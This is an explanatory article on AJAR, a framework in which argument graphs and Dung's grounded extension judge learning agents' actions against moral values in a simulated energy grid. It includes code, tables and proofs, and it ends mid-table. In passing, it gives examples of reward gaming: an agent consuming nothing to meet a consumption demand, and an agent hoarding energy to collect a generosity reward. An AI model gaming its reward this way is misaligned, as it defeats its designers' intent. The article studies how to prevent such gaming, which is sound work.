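# Judging an agent's action against a moral value with argument graphs and the grounded extension

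## What it means to judge an action by arguments

Machine ethics is the branch of artificial intelligence research that tries to give machines moral principles, or a procedure for resolving moral dilemmas. Some researchers in the field represent a moral value, such as fairness or care for the environment, as a set of arguments and a record of which arguments undermine which others. A program can then take a description of what an agent did, pick out the arguments that are true of that case, work out which survive the objections, and use those to judge how well the action respected the value. The method for finding the surviving arguments comes from abstract argumentation, a theory that the computer scientist Phan Minh Dung published in 1995. *AJAR* (2023), by Benoît Alcaraz, Olivier Boissier, Rémy Chaput and Christopher Leturc, applies this method in a framework where such programs supervise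 artificial agents while the agents learn.

The program that evaluates an action is called a *judge*, and each judge handles exactly one moral value. Its input is a *situation*, which consists of the state of the world, the action, and the action's immediate consequences. A judge evaluates the action after the agent has acted.

### Judging and deciding

Judging whether an action was good is often easier than deciding what to do. Chaput explains why in a chapter of his doctoral thesis, *Designing a reward function through symbolic judgments*. A morally almost perfect action may leave the agent with only poor options later, while a slightly worse one may keep better options open. Choosing between them requires weighing the consequences of each action in each situation, which is intractable if the future has no fixed end. A judge only has to decide whether this action, in these circumstances,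 supported the value or went against it. Chaput assumes that people can do this well enough to write their answers down, and the rest of the method depends on that assumption.

A learning agent decides which action to take. In reinforcement learning, the agent acts, receives a number called the *reward*, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward over time. Chaput, Boissier and Guillermin (2023) explain in *Adaptive reinforcement learning of multi-agent ethically-aligned behaviours* that the reward indicates only how satisfactory the action was, so the agent has to try alternatives to discover whether another would have been better. The learning algorithm also credits an action for where it leads, so an action with a middling reward now can be worth taking if it makes good options available later. The judge's task is therefore fairly separate from the learning algorithm's, since the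 judge scores single actions and the algorithm handles long-term effects. However, a badly designed judge will train the agent towards the wrong behaviour.

### The energy grid

Most of the worked examples for AJAR come from a simulated neighbourhood whose buildings share electricity. The small version has 20 households, 5 offices and 1 school, and a larger version has about four times as many buildings. Each building is a learning agent that needs a certain amount of energy at every step, which represents an hour. The designers took these amounts from a public data set of consumption in the United States.

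A local hydroelectric plant supplies energy to everyone. Each building also produces a little energy itself, from sources such as solar panels, and stores it in a battery. Buildings can also buy and sell energy through the national grid, whose sources are more polluting. The agent observes eleven quantities. Eight are common to all buildings, such as the hour and the energy available, and three are private to the agent, such as its battery charge. It then sets six quantities, which cover consuming, storing, giving, buying and selling energy. Each setting is between 0 and 1, and the simulator scales it to the size of the building. A household has a range of 2,500 watt-hours, so a consumption setting of 0.78 means 1,950 watt-hours.

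The designers made energy scarce most of the time. If every building tries to meet its own needs in full, the neighbourhood will most likely over-consume, so the moral values can conflict.

### One value at a time

A judge's verdict is much narrower than what people ordinarily mean by a moral judgment. In *Ethical Judgment of Agents’ Behaviors in Multi-Agent Systems*, Cointe, Bonnet and Boissier (2016) borrow moral philosophy's distinction between a theory of the good and a theory of the right. A theory of the good consists of the moral values and rules that determine whether a behaviour is good or bad. A theory of the right determines what is acceptable when those rules must be reconciled with needs, desires and abilities. For example, stealing is bad according to most theories of the good, yet some philosophers accept that a starving orphan may take an apple from a supermarket.

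Cointe and colleagues also work through a harder case, which goes back to Benjamin Constant's objection to Kant. Agent A hides in B's house from C, who wants to kill A. C asks B where A is and threatens to kill B too. B has two moral rules, to prevent murders and not to lie, and would like to avoid trouble with C. Telling the truth satisfies the rule against lying, while lying or refusing to answer satisfies the rule about murder, so each option satisfies at least one moral rule. Cointe and colleagues have to add three ethical principles, and rank them, to judge refusal the rightful action.

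AJAR's judges do only the work of a theory of the good, and each does it for a single value. The energy grid has four:

- security of supply, which encourages a building to meet its own needs
- affordability, which encourages it not to pay too much
- inclusiveness, which concerns how evenly comfort is spread over the buildings
- environmental sustainability, which discourages trade with the national grid

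A household that goes without electricity rather than buy it from the national grid can score well on sustainability and badly on security of supply in the same hour. Both verdicts are correct, but each judges the action against only one value. A good score on one value can also be easy to get. Chaput and colleagues note that, under some simpler reward formulas on the same grid, an agent can satisfy a demand not to over-consume by consuming nothing. To combine the verdicts of several judges into one reward, the designer has to add a rule called the *aggregation function*. The most familiar example is the plain average.

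Verdicts also depend on the information the judge has. In a small program that Cointe and colleagues wrote to demonstrate their model, Little John gives to Peter, and Robin Hood believes that Paul is the only poor person around. The program classes the gift as unethical when it uses Robin Hood's beliefs, but as ethical when the programmers substitute Little John's beliefs, in which Peter is poor and Paul is rich. AJAR's judges can compare a household's consumption with the average because they have access to the full state of the simulation, including other buildings' actions.

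### Excuses, and exceptions to excuses

The obvious way to write down a value is as a rule with a threshold. Chaput's thesis gives an example for sustainability, in which buying more than 100 watts from the national grid is immoral and buying 100 or less is moral. Suppose a school buys 300 watts because its battery is empty and the hydroelectric plant has no more to supply. Most people would accept that as an excuse, but not if they learned that the battery was empty because the school had sold its contents at a profit an hour earlier.

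The rule doesn't take either fact into account. A designer can add exceptions, and exceptions to those exceptions, but every new circumstance means changing a condition that already worked. Chaput and colleagues describe the same problem with "Thou shalt not kill" and a second rule that permits killing in self-defence, because somebody has to define exactly when the second rule takes precedence. People also consider circumstances when they assign blame, according to psychological work summarised in *Models for ethical autonomous agents* (Boissier, Bonnet and colleagues, 2017). Once they have established that a violation was intentional, they consider the reasons for it. Self-defence typically reduces the blame, and selfish or vengeful motives increase it.

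An *argument graph* keeps the same information in separate pieces. Its nodes are arguments and its arrows are attacks. An excuse is a node with an arrow to whatever it excuses, and an exception to the excuse is another node with an arrow to the excuse. Chaput imagines an agent that hoards energy in one hour to give away in the next and earn a high reward for generosity. The designer can fix this without changing the rest of the graph by adding an argument, true whenever the agent stored a lot of energy in the previous hour, that attacks the argument "has given energy".

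Rules can express exceptions too, and a patient programmer could get the same verdicts from nested conditions. The claimed advantage of graphs is practical, in that people can add to them piece by piece and a lawyer or an ethicist can see from the drawing what conflicts with what. This is plausible, but Chaput acknowledges that he did not test it with users.

### The last word

Dung set aside the content of arguments and looked only at the attacks among them. Alcaraz (2026), in *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, quotes the old saying Dung used to sum up the intuition: "The one who has the last word laughs best". An argument stands if nothing attacks it, or if each of its attackers is itself attacked by an argument that stands.

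Chaput's thesis illustrates this with three arguments about a building's consumption, which are easier to follow with short names:

- *Moderation*: the agent did not consume too much.
- *Above average*: the agent consumed more than the average of all agents. This attacks *moderation*.
- *Shortage*: the agent had been short of energy for several steps. This attacks *above average*.

Nothing attacks *shortage*, so it is accepted, and *above average*, which it attacks, is rejected. *Moderation* is then accepted again, because its only attacker has been rejected. *Shortage* is said to *defend* *moderation* by attacking its attacker, and the return of *moderation* is called *reinstatement*.

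An attack need not contradict the argument it targets. A building that has been short of energy for hours may well have consumed more than the average. *Shortage* is consistent with that fact, but stops it from counting against the building. For the same reason, "too much" must mean something other than "more than average". If both phrases had the same test, *moderation* would be false of any building above the average, and no defence could restore it.

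A fourth argument, that the agent caused its own shortage by selling what it had stored, could attack *shortage*. Then *shortage* is rejected, *above average* is accepted again and *moderation* is rejected again. Each argument added to the end of the chain reverses the status of every argument before it.

An argument with several attackers is defended only if all of them are defeated. Alcaraz draws a graph in which *b* and *d* both attack *a*, *c* attacks *b*, and *d* attacks *c*. The attack from *c* on *b* is not enough to defend *a*, because *d* also attacks *a* and nothing attacks *d*. Since *d* also defeats *c*, the only attacker of *b*, the accepted arguments are *b* and *d*.

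### The procedure in four steps

1. **Write the graph.** The designer lists in advance every argument that might bear on the value, draws the attacks, and gives each argument a condition that a computer can test. Each argument is *pro* (the action respected the value), *con* (the action went against it) or *neutral*. Neutral arguments matter only through their attacks.
2. **Filter it.** Given a situation, the judge tests the conditions and drops every argument that is false, along with its attacks. The arguments that remain are *live*, and together with the attacks among them they make up the *filtered graph*.
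3. **Compute the grounded extension.** The judge accepts the live arguments that nothing attacks, discards whatever they attack, accepts any argument that now has no attacker left, and repeats until nothing changes. The resulting set is the *grounded extension*. Every graph has exactly one, though it may be empty.
4. **Read off a verdict.** A *scoring function* turns the accepted pro and con arguments into a number, and that number goes into the agent's reward.

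In this example, *moderation* is a pro argument, *above average* is a con argument and *shortage* is neutral. Suppose that "too much" means over 2,000 watt-hours and that the average building consumed 1,200 watt-hours (both figures are invented). The results for four households follow.

| Household | Live arguments | Accepted arguments | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumed 1,000, no shortage | *moderation* | *moderation* | respected the value |
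| Consumed 1,500, no shortage | *moderation*, *above average* | *above average* | went against it |
| Consumed 1,500 after a shortage | all three | *moderation*, *shortage* | respected the value |
| Consumed 2,300 after a shortage | *above average*, *shortage* | *shortage* | neither |

The household in the last row has an excuse, which defeats the reproach. But it earns no credit, because *moderation* was never active and so can't be reinstated.

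### From Ethicaa to AJAR

Researchers worked on judging other agents before they used argument graphs. Those in Ethicaa, a project on the ethics of autonomous agents funded by the French National Research Agency, observed that earlier designs mostly gave a single agent its own ethics and treated other agents as part of the environment. Cointe and colleagues therefore designed a judgment process that an agent can run to choose its own action, or run on another agent's situation to compare the result with what that agent actually did. The model was qualitative and classed each action only as rightful or not.

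By 2017 the project had turned to formal argumentation, but still used it to decide what an agent should do. Boissier and colleagues built a graph for an artificial agent monitoring a patient who asks it not to tell the physician anything. If the patient is endangering his health by eating sweets, the graph yields one acceptable set of arguments, and the agent should inform the physician and not promise secrecy. If he is not eating sweets, it yields three acceptable sets, which the researchers interpret as a dilemma. Several sets may be useful to an agent choosing what to do, but a judge that must return a number after every action needs a single answer. Chaput prefers the grounded extension for this reason and because a computer can find it quickly.

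AJAR grew out of two student internships. In a 2020 master's thesis, Jérémy Duval adapted the Ethicaa agents to produce rewards. His judges kept the step that evaluates actions against moral values and dropped the steps that establish which actions are possible or desirable, since these have no use once the action has happened. In a 2021 master's thesis, Alcaraz replaced the logical rules with argument graphs, and Leturc contributed his knowledge of argumentation. The four authors presented the framework at a conference on multi-agent systems in 2023. Alcaraz has since applied the approach to *norms*, meaning obligations, permissions and prohibitions, arguing that an agent should not be free to trade an obligation for success at its task.

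## Writing a moral value as a graph of arguments

Before a judge can evaluate an action, a designer has to write the moral value down. In AJAR the written form is an *Argumentation Framework for Judging a Decision*, which is an argument graph with a role for each node. *Designing a reward function through symbolic judgments* defines it as a tuple of four parts, ⟨*Args*, *Att*, *Pros*, *Cons*⟩:

- *Args* is a non-empty set of arguments. Each has a name and an *activation condition*, which is a function from situations to {0, 1}.
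- *Att* is a set of ordered pairs of arguments. The pair (*a*, *b*) means that *a* attacks *b*.
- *Pros* is a subset of *Args*. Its members indicate that the action respected the value.
- *Cons* is a subset of *Args*. Its members indicate that the action went against the value.

An argument that belongs to neither *Pros* nor *Cons* is neutral. In Alcaraz's sustainability example, "high gas emissions" is a con argument, and the neutral argument "not often activated" attacks it.

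The activation condition is a yes-or-no test, so an argument is never partly live. The tests use quantities that the simulator has already calculated, such as the building's comfort or the average comfort of all buildings. Each argument can also have a description in ordinary language, but the judge ignores it and relies on the test instead. The online project ethicsai hosts the AJAR program library and the energy-grid simulator, and publishes a graph for each of the grid's four values. In the sustainability graph, found in ethicsai's *Source code for smartgrid.rewards.argumentation.env_sustain*, one argument has the description "global available energy is high", but its test is true when the available energy is low.

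A full graph usually contains arguments that can't be true together, such as "good comfort" and "bad comfort". The designer doesn't need to draw attacks between them, because their tests prevent them from being live at the same time.

### From choosing an option to judging an action

This definition is a cut-down version of the decision-making framework in *Using arguments for making and explaining decisions* (Amgoud and Prade, 2009). In that framework, the decision-maker first builds arguments about what is true and about the available options, and uses the attacks among them to establish which arguments are acceptable. The decision-maker then uses the accepted arguments to compare the options two at a time. A comparison may consider only the pros, only the cons, or both, or it may merge the pros and cons into a single argument.

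Amgoud and Prade also distinguish goals, which the decision-maker wants to reach, from *rejections*, which are outcomes to avoid. Both are ranked by priority. An option has a point in its favour if it is certain to reach a goal or avoid a rejection, and a point against it if it is certain to miss a goal or lead to a rejection.

AJAR keeps the attacks, the test of acceptability, and the division into pros and cons. It drops the set of options, since a judge has nothing to choose between. It also drops the ranked goals and rejections, and the arguments about beliefs. Vesic's master's thesis, *An abstract argumentation framework for decision making* (2008), supervised by Amgoud, gives an example of arguments about beliefs. Billy's clock shows 14:00 and his computer shows 15:00, so he has two arguments that attack each other. He then learns that the clock is broken, which defeats the argument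 for 14:00. An AJAR judge doesn't need such arguments because it gets the time from the simulator, but without them the graph cannot represent doubt about what happened.

Vesic objected to the two-step design because he thought the good options should follow directly from the accepted arguments, without a separate comparison. AJAR is open to a similar objection, because the designer still has to choose a scoring function to turn the accepted arguments into a verdict.

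The software still reflects the framework's origin. According to ethicsai's *ajar.argument.Argument*, each argument has a list of decisions it supports and a list of decisions it counters. For instance, "Clouds in the sky" supports the decision to take an umbrella. In AJAR's published graphs, the only entry in either list is `moral`, meaning the action was moral with respect to the value in question.

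### Charges, excuses and cancelled excuses

Much of a typical graph consists of con arguments, or *charges*, together with their excuses and the conditions that cancel those excuses.

The inclusiveness graph, in ethicsai's *Source code for smartgrid.rewards.argumentation.inclusiveness*, has a clear example. A building faces a charge if its comfort is at least 5 percentage points above the average. Being a school is an excuse. Having comfort at least 10 points above the average cancels the excuse, and is also a charge in its own right. A household 7 points above the average therefore has one con argument against it, while a school in the same position has none. A school 12 points above the average has two, because the larger gap counts against it and also restores the original charge. (None of these buildings has given any energy away, which can be an excuse too.)

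The sustainability graph uses the same pattern with a different kind of cancelling condition. Comfort below 95% counts against a building. Drawing more than half of its battery's capacity excuses the building, presumably because it was relying on its own stored energy, but consuming over 110% of its need cancels the excuse. Over-consumption is neutral in this graph, so it does not count against a building that never needed the excuse. In the affordability graph, over-consumption is a con argument, so the same fact can have different roles in the graphs of different values.

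### Ladders of thresholds

Yes-or-no tests are awkward when the moral question is one of degree. AJAR handles such questions with several arguments about the same quantity. Chaput's thesis gives the example of three arguments with thresholds at 10%, 20% and 30% above average consumption. If a building consumed 27% more than the average, the first two are live. The number of live arguments, from zero to three, is a rough measure of the excess consumption.

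The spacing of the thresholds determines how quickly blame accumulates. The affordability graph, in ethicsai's *Source code for smartgrid.rewards.argumentation.affordability*, has separate charges against the agent for buying more than 10%, 30%, 50% and 75% of the building's need. An increase from 9% to 31% adds two charges, but an increase from 31% to 49% adds none, and neither does any increase beyond 75%.

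These gaps matter for a learning agent. The thesis considers a judge that gives credit to an agent only if it consumes no more than 10% above the average. An agent that cuts its consumption from 20% to 12% above the average has improved but still gets no credit. A formula that measures the distance from the threshold would reflect every watt-hour saved. Adding thresholds at 20% and 30% helps with larger changes, but an agent that goes from 19% to 12% still gets the same judgment. The designer can add more thresholds, but this makes the graph larger and harder to read.

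Ladders do have one advantage over a single formula: an excuse can attack some thresholds and not others. In the affordability graph, comfort above 91% excuses only the lowest charge for buying, whereas comfort of at least 98% excuses all four. Suppose a household has lost money on its energy trades and bought 60% of its need, so that three of the charges apply. Two charges remain if its comfort is 95%, but none remain at 99%, provided that it didn't over-consume.

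In the graph for security of supply, the designer similarly limits how much discomfort an energy shortage can excuse. In ethicsai's *Source code for smartgrid.rewards.argumentation.supply_security*, comfort below 91%, 85% and 75% are separate charges, and a shortage on the grid excuses only the charge for falling below 91%. During a shortage, a building at 88% is fully excused, while one at 80% still faces the charge for falling below 85%.

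### The running example

The example below simplifies the published affordability graph to make it easier to follow. The later worked examples also use this smaller graph.

| Label | Argument | Role | Live when |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | bought much energy | con | the building bought more than 50% of its need |
| P | positive payoff | pro | its payoff is zero or more |
| N | bought no energy | pro | it bought at most 10% of its need |
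| G | good comfort | neutral | its comfort is at least 98% |
| O | over-consumed from the grid | neutral | it consumed more than 110% of its need |

G and P attack B, and O attacks G. In the definition's notation, *Args* = {B, P, N, G, O}, *Att* = {(G, B), (P, B), (O, G)}, *Pros* = {P, N} and *Cons* = {B}.

ethicsai's *The SmartGrid use-case* defines the payoff as the sum of what the agent has gained and lost by trading with the national grid. Comfort is what the agent gets from consuming energy. The grid in O is the neighbourhood's own. The tests for P, N and G come from the published graph, which explains why a payoff of exactly zero counts as "positive" and why a building that bought a little energy can count as having bought none.

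In the AJAR library, the designer creates an empty graph, adds the arguments one at a time, and then adds the attacks:

```python
from ajar import AFDM, Argument

graph = AFDM()
graph.add_argument(Argument(
    "B", "bought much energy",
    lambda s: s["buy"] > 0.5 * s["self_need"],
    counter=["moral"]))
graph.add_argument(Argument(
    "P", "positive payoff",
    lambda s: s["payoff"] >= 0,
    support=["moral"]))
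graph.add_argument(Argument(
    "N", "bought no energy",
    lambda s: s["buy"] <= 0.1 * s["self_need"],
    support=["moral"]))
graph.add_argument(Argument(
    "G", "good comfort",
    lambda s: s["self_comfort"] >= 0.98))
graph.add_argument(Argument(
    "O", "over-consumed from the grid",
    lambda s: s["consumption"] > 1.1 * s["self_need"]))

graph.add_attack_relation("G", "B")
graph.add_attack_relation("P", "B")
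graph.add_attack_relation("O", "G")
```

Each argument has a name, a description and a test, in that order. The test is the expression after `lambda s:`, where `s` is the situation. `support` makes an argument pro and `counter` makes it con. G and O have neither, so they are neutral. An argument without a test is always live. The ethicsai tutorial *Argumentation-based reward functions* spells some identifiers differently (`supports`, `counters` and `add_attack_relationship`), but the published graphs use the spellings above. The tutorial also points to a visual editor that produces the code from a drawing.

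### What the arrows claim

The arrow from G to B represents the designer's view that a large purchase is acceptable if it keeps the building comfortable. The arrow from P to B represents the view that a building can buy as much as it likes as long as its trades leave it no worse off. The arrow from O to G means that comfort excuses a large purchase only if the building kept roughly to what it needed. *Argumentation graphs*, an appendix to Chaput's thesis, explains the corresponding arrows of the published graph in much the same way.

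Missing arrows express moral positions too. O does not attack P, so a household that over-consumed and bought a lot of energy still has an excuse if its payoff is positive. The designer may believe that a household that makes money can afford its purchases, whatever they were for, or may not have thought of the case, and the graph would look the same either way.

An arrow can also affect arguments beyond the one it points to. *Argumentation Frameworks with Attack Classification* (2022) notes that attacks in Dung's theory both create conflicts and defend other arguments, and it proposes graphs in which the designer specifies the role of each attack. AJAR has only ordinary attacks, which play both roles. In its published affordability graph, a pro argument called "bias" is always live, and the charge of buying more than 75% of the building's need attacks it. Good comfort attacks that charge,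 so it also restores the credit from "bias", even if the designer only wanted comfort to remove blame.

The published graph has 13 arguments and 15 attacks. The running example leaves out "bias", the ladders, and the arguments for average and bad comfort. The most important difference is that O in the running example stands for a ladder of three con arguments in the published graph. In both graphs, comfort no longer excuses a building that over-consumes, but in the published graph the building also has at least one con argument against it.

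### Blame and missing credit

Suppose a household bought no energy, had a payoff of zero and spent the hour at 85% comfort. It saved money by going without. If the designer thinks this shouldn't count as a success for affordability, there are two basic ways to represent that judgment. The designer can make the discomfort a con argument, which counts against the household, or a neutral argument that attacks the pros, which removes the credit for saving money without adding blame.

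The published graph takes the second option. Its argument "comfort below 90%" is neutral and attacks both "positive payoff" and "not buy energy". The table compares this with the alternatives for the same household, assuming it didn't over-consume.

| Treatment of the discomfort | Accepted pros | Accepted cons |
|---|---|---|
| No argument about it | 3 | 0 |
| Neutral, attacks two pros (as published) | 1 | 0 |
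| Con, attacks nothing | 3 | 1 |
| Con, attacks two pros | 1 | 1 |

Only the pro "bias" survives in the second and fourth rows. The effect of losing the other pros depends on the scoring function. If the score is the share of pros among the accepted pros and cons, one pro and no cons give the same score as three pros and no cons, so the neutral attacker does not change this household's score.

The choice should depend on whether the fact is bad by the value's own standard. A cold home isn't expensive, so there is a good case for making it neutral under affordability. Security of supply is meant to prevent cold homes, and the published graph for that value treats low comfort as a con. The inclusiveness graph uses both methods on one quantity, how far a building's comfort falls below the average. A building at least 5 points below gets no credit for giving energy away, and at 10 points below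 it also has a con argument against it. The designer evidently didn't want to credit buildings for giving away energy they needed themselves.

The same distinction applies to an agent that hoards energy to give it away an hour later. Attacking "has given energy" removes the reward for the gift but doesn't penalise the hoarding. If hoarding is wrong even when no gift follows, the graph needs a con argument about hoarding.

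Arguments that are always live, like "bias", let the designer set a starting point. Under affordability, every building starts with one pro argument, which it can lose by buying too much. A purchase above 75% of its need therefore counts against it twice if nothing excuses it, because the purchase adds a con argument and removes the pro argument. The sustainability graph also has an always-live con argument, so every building starts with one argument against it, which it can defeat by having its battery more than 80% full.

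### What the designer has encoded

The judge assesses affordability using a list of *defeasible* reasons, which count for or against an action unless something defeats them. Each reason depends on a fact that the program can observe. No part of the graph defines affordability. A comment in the source code describes the value as "promoting not paying too much", but it is for human readers and the judge does not use it.

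The step from an observable fact to a moral reason resembles what Alcaraz, following the philosopher John Searle, calls a counts-as rule. Taking an item from a shop and leaving without paying counts as stealing, unless the person is the shop's manager. In the running example, buying more than half of one's need counts against affordability, unless the building is comfortable or its payoff is positive. The designer makes most of the moral judgments by choosing these rules when writing the graph. The program applies the rules but cannot check whether they are good.

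AJAR's arrows also commit the designer to treating excuses as exceptions. Once G has defeated B, the purchase no longer counts against the household. Alcaraz contrasts two ways to understand cases where special circumstances permit someone not to do what a general obligation requires. On one reading, not doing it is still a violation. On the other, which Alcaraz attributes to Sergot and Prakken, the circumstances create an exception and there is no violation. The exception reading is too simple for some moral cases. A person who breaks a promise in order to help at an accident has a good excuse, but may still owe an apology. To keep part of the objection after the excuse, the designer has to add another con argument that the excuse doesn't attack.

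The graph has no numerical weights, so a single undefeated excuse removes a charge completely, even if the charge is serious and the excuse is slight. Designers can make a consideration more important by giving it more thresholds, letting it attack more arguments, or protecting it from attack. Chaput suggests using weighted graphs instead, in which a weak attack would reduce an argument's weight without removing the argument. Other frameworks attach ranked values to the arguments, but AJAR keeps each value in a separate graph.

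Because so much depends on the arrows, two designers can agree on the description of a value and still encode different moral views. Chaput's thesis contains two such encodings of affordability. The one in *Logic-based rules*, another of its appendices, is a short set of rules that don't mention comfort. Under these rules, buying more than 100 units of energy goes against the value if the building's losses exceed its budget. Suppose a household bought most of its energy, is very comfortable, did not over-consume, and has lost more than its budget. Its purchase goes against the value under the rules. In the published graph, good comfort defeats every argument against buying, and no con argument remains. Both versions are meant to discourage paying too much, but only the graph lets comfort justify a loss that the household cannot afford.

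## Finding the arguments that survive in a given situation

A finished graph contains arguments for every case the designer thought of, and many of them are false for any particular action. The judge first removes the false ones, then works out which of the remaining arguments survive attack.

### Filtering the graph

In *Designing a reward function through symbolic judgments*, Chaput writes the filter as a function, ε, which turns a situation into a smaller graph. If *L* is the set of live arguments, the filtered graph consists of:

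- the arguments in *L*
- the attacks in *Att* that start and end in *L*
- the members of *Pros* and *Cons* that belong to *L*

In *Computational Problems in Formal Argumentation and their Complexity*, Dvořák and Dunne define the same operation for any argument graph, as restricting the graph to some of its arguments. The filtered graph is therefore an ordinary argument graph, and everything Dung proved about such graphs applies to it.

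The running example has five arguments (B, P, N, G and O), so there are 32 ways to choose which of them are live. B and N can't be live together, because a building can't buy both more than 50% of its need and at most 10% of it in the same hour. That leaves at most 24 filtered graphs. The designer draws one graph, and the filter produces the others as situations arise.

The judge has to remove the false arguments before it computes the grounded extension. In the full graph of the running example, nothing attacks P, N or O, while P attacks B and O attacks G. If the judge computed the grounded extension first, it would get {P, N, O} whatever the building did. Removing the false arguments afterwards could only shrink this set, so B would never be in it and the judge could never find that a household had bought too much. P, the excuse "positive payoff", would defeat B even for a household that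 had lost money. Filtering first removes P in that case, so it cannot defeat B.

False charges can also defeat arguments that should survive. In the published affordability graph, a building that bought 60% of its need should keep the credit from "bias". It does so only because the filter removes the 75% charge, along with that charge's attack on "bias".

The AJAR software follows this order. According to ethicsai's *ajar.judging_agent.JudgingAgent*, the judge keeps the full graph, derives a filtered one for the current situation, and computes the grounded extension from that. It also records how often each argument was "activated", meaning accepted, not merely live. A charge that was true but excused therefore looks the same in the record as a charge that was false. To find out whether agents are avoiding large purchases or only making them under an excuse, a user would have to log the live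 arguments as well.

### Sets of arguments that can stand together

*On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning* (Dung, 1995) introduces the grounded extension through a series of definitions. Let *S* be a set of arguments in a graph.

- *S* is *conflict-free* if no argument in *S* attacks an argument in *S*. This also rules out any argument that attacks itself.
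- An argument *a* is *acceptable* with respect to *S* if, for every argument *b* that attacks *a*, some argument in *S* attacks *b*. In other words, *S* defends *a*.
- *S* is *admissible* if it is conflict-free and every argument in *S* is acceptable with respect to *S*.
- *S* is a *complete extension* if it is admissible and contains every argument that is acceptable with respect to *S*.
- The *grounded extension* is the smallest complete extension, the one that lies inside all the others.

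An argument that nothing attacks is acceptable with respect to every set, including the empty one, because there is no attacker to answer.

The definitions are easier to tell apart on a small graph. When only B (bought much energy), G (good comfort) and O (over-consumed from the grid) are live in the running example, O attacks G and G attacks B. Five of the eight subsets of these arguments are conflict-free.

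| Conflict-free set | Arguments it defends | Admissible | Complete |
|---|---|---|---|
| ∅ | O | yes | no |
| {B} | O | no | no |
| {G} | O | no | no |
| {O} | O, B | yes | no |
| {O, B} | O, B | yes | yes |

{B} is not admissible because G attacks B and nothing in the set attacks G. {O} is admissible because it attacks every argument that attacks its members. But O also defends B by attacking G, and {O} leaves B out, so {O} isn't complete. Only {O, B} contains exactly the arguments it defends, so it is the only complete extension and therefore the grounded one.

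Other graphs have several complete extensions. Chaput's thesis defines a grounded extension as a complete extension with no smaller complete extension inside it, which alone would allow a graph to have more than one. Dung proved that one complete extension is contained in all the others, so each graph has exactly one grounded extension.

### Building the set from the bottom up

Nobody needs to list subsets to find the grounded extension. Dung defined a *characteristic function*, *F*, which takes a set of arguments and returns everything that the set defends:

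*F*(*S*) = {*a* ∈ *Args* : *S* defends *a*}

The second column of the table lists the values of *F* for that graph. A conflict-free set *S* is a complete extension exactly when *F*(*S*) = *S*, that is, when *S* is a *fixed point* of *F*. The grounded extension is the least fixed point, and a program can compute it by starting with the empty set and applying *F* repeatedly until the set stops changing.

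In Dung's opening example, two people from countries at war argue over who is blocking negotiations. The first blames the second's government because it doesn't recognise the first's. The second replies that neither government recognises the other. These two arguments attack each other. The first speaker then says that the second's government is a terrorist one, which would justify not recognising it, so this third argument attacks the reply. Only the third argument is unattacked, so *F*(∅) contains only that argument. It defends the first argument against the reply, so applying *F* again adds the first argument. Another application adds nothing, so the grounded extension contains both of the first speaker's arguments, even though one of them is in a mutual attack.

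The method always works on a finite graph because adding members to *S* never reduces what *S* defends. The existing members still attack the same arguments, so if *S* ⊆ *T*, then *F*(*S*) ⊆ *F*(*T*).

1. The empty set is a subset of *F*(∅). Applying *F* to both sides gives *F*(∅) ⊆ *F*(*F*(∅)), and so on, so each set in the sequence contains the one before it.
2. The graph is finite, so the sets can't keep growing. At some point *F*(*S*) = *S*.
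3. Let *E* be any fixed point. The empty set is a subset of *E*, so *F*(∅) ⊆ *F*(*E*) = *E*. The same step applies to every later set in the sequence, so the final set also lies inside *E*.

The final set is therefore a fixed point that lies inside every other fixed point. There can't be two such sets, because each would have to lie inside the other.

We still need to check that the set has no internal conflicts. Suppose *S* is conflict-free but defends two arguments, *a* and *b*, where *a* attacks *b*. Since *S* defends *b*, some *c* in *S* attacks *a*. Since *S* also defends *a*, some *d* in *S* attacks *c*. This contradicts the assumption that *S* is conflict-free, because *c* and *d* are both in *S*. The sequence starts with the empty set, which has no conflicts, so no later set has any either.

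*Notes on Abstract Argumentation Theory* (2018) uses the Knaster–Tarski theorem, a general result about functions of this type, to prove existence and uniqueness for infinite graphs too. A judge's graph is finite, so the elementary proof is enough.

The construction also explains why the literature calls the grounded extension sceptical. *On the Complexity of the Grounded Semantics for Infinite Argumentation Frameworks* (2025) characterises it as what a maximally sceptical reasoner should accept. Every argument in the extension either has no attackers or depends on a chain of defenders that starts from arguments with none. An argument can't enter merely by attacking its own attacker. Someone can therefore trace each charge or credit a judge accepts back to live arguments that nothing in the case attacks.

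### The procedure

An equivalent method deletes arguments as it goes, which is easier to follow by hand. *Extension-based Semantics of Abstract Dialectical Frameworks* (2014) presents it as an alternative way to compute the grounded extension. With the filter in front, the whole step looks like this:

```text
function SURVIVORS(graph, situation):
    live      ← arguments whose test is true in the situation
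    attacks   ← attacks in the graph that start and end in live
    accepted  ← empty set
    remaining ← live

    repeat:
        new ← arguments in remaining
              that nothing in remaining attacks
        hit ← arguments in remaining
              that some argument in new attacks
        add new to accepted
        remove new and hit from remaining
    until new is empty

    return accepted
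```

Deletion gives the same result as applying *F*. When an argument has no attackers left in `remaining`, the procedure has deleted all its original attackers. None of them was accepted, because accepting one would have deleted the argument as its target. So each was deleted as the target of an accepted argument, which means the accepted set defends the argument.

Every round except the last removes at least one argument, so the loop ends after at most *n* + 1 rounds on a graph with *n* live arguments. The order of work within a round doesn't affect the result. Deleting arguments only removes attacks, so an argument without attackers can't acquire one later, and a program that accepted such arguments one at a time would end with the same set.

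Some arguments may still be in `remaining` when the loop stops, neither accepted nor defeated. In some graphs, this happens to every live argument.

As written, the procedure rechecks the remaining attacks every round, which is wasteful when a long chain needs many rounds. A program can avoid this by counting each argument's attackers at the start. When it defeats an argument, it subtracts one from the count of everything that argument attacked, and it accepts any argument whose count reaches zero. This way, it follows each attack at most once.

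The AJAR researchers used an algorithm from *Computing Grounded Extensions Of Abstract Argumentation Frameworks* (Nofal, Atkinson and Dunne, 2021). It runs in O(|V| + |E|) time, where |V| is the number of arguments and |E| is the number of attacks, so its running time grows at most in proportion to the size of the graph. The best earlier algorithm took O(|V| + |S||E|) time, where |S| is the number of arguments in the grounded extension, so it could be much slower on large graphs where many arguments survive.

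The difference is modest for a graph with 13 arguments and 15 attacks, like the one for affordability. If four arguments survive, the two expressions come to 28 and 73, ignoring constant factors. But the judges have to compute extensions very often. The small energy grid has 26 buildings and four values, so the judges compute 104 extensions per simulated hour, or about 911,000 per simulated year. For the larger grid, with 101 buildings, they compute about 3.5 million per year.

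### The running example in three situations

A household needs 2,000 watt-hours and buys 1,200, or 60% of its need. The charge B is live and N (bought no energy) is not. The household's comfort is 99%, so G is also live. In the running example, G and P attack B, and O attacks G. The three situations below differ only in how much the household consumed and whether its trades with the national grid made or lost money.

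| | Situation 1 | Situation 2 | Situation 3 |
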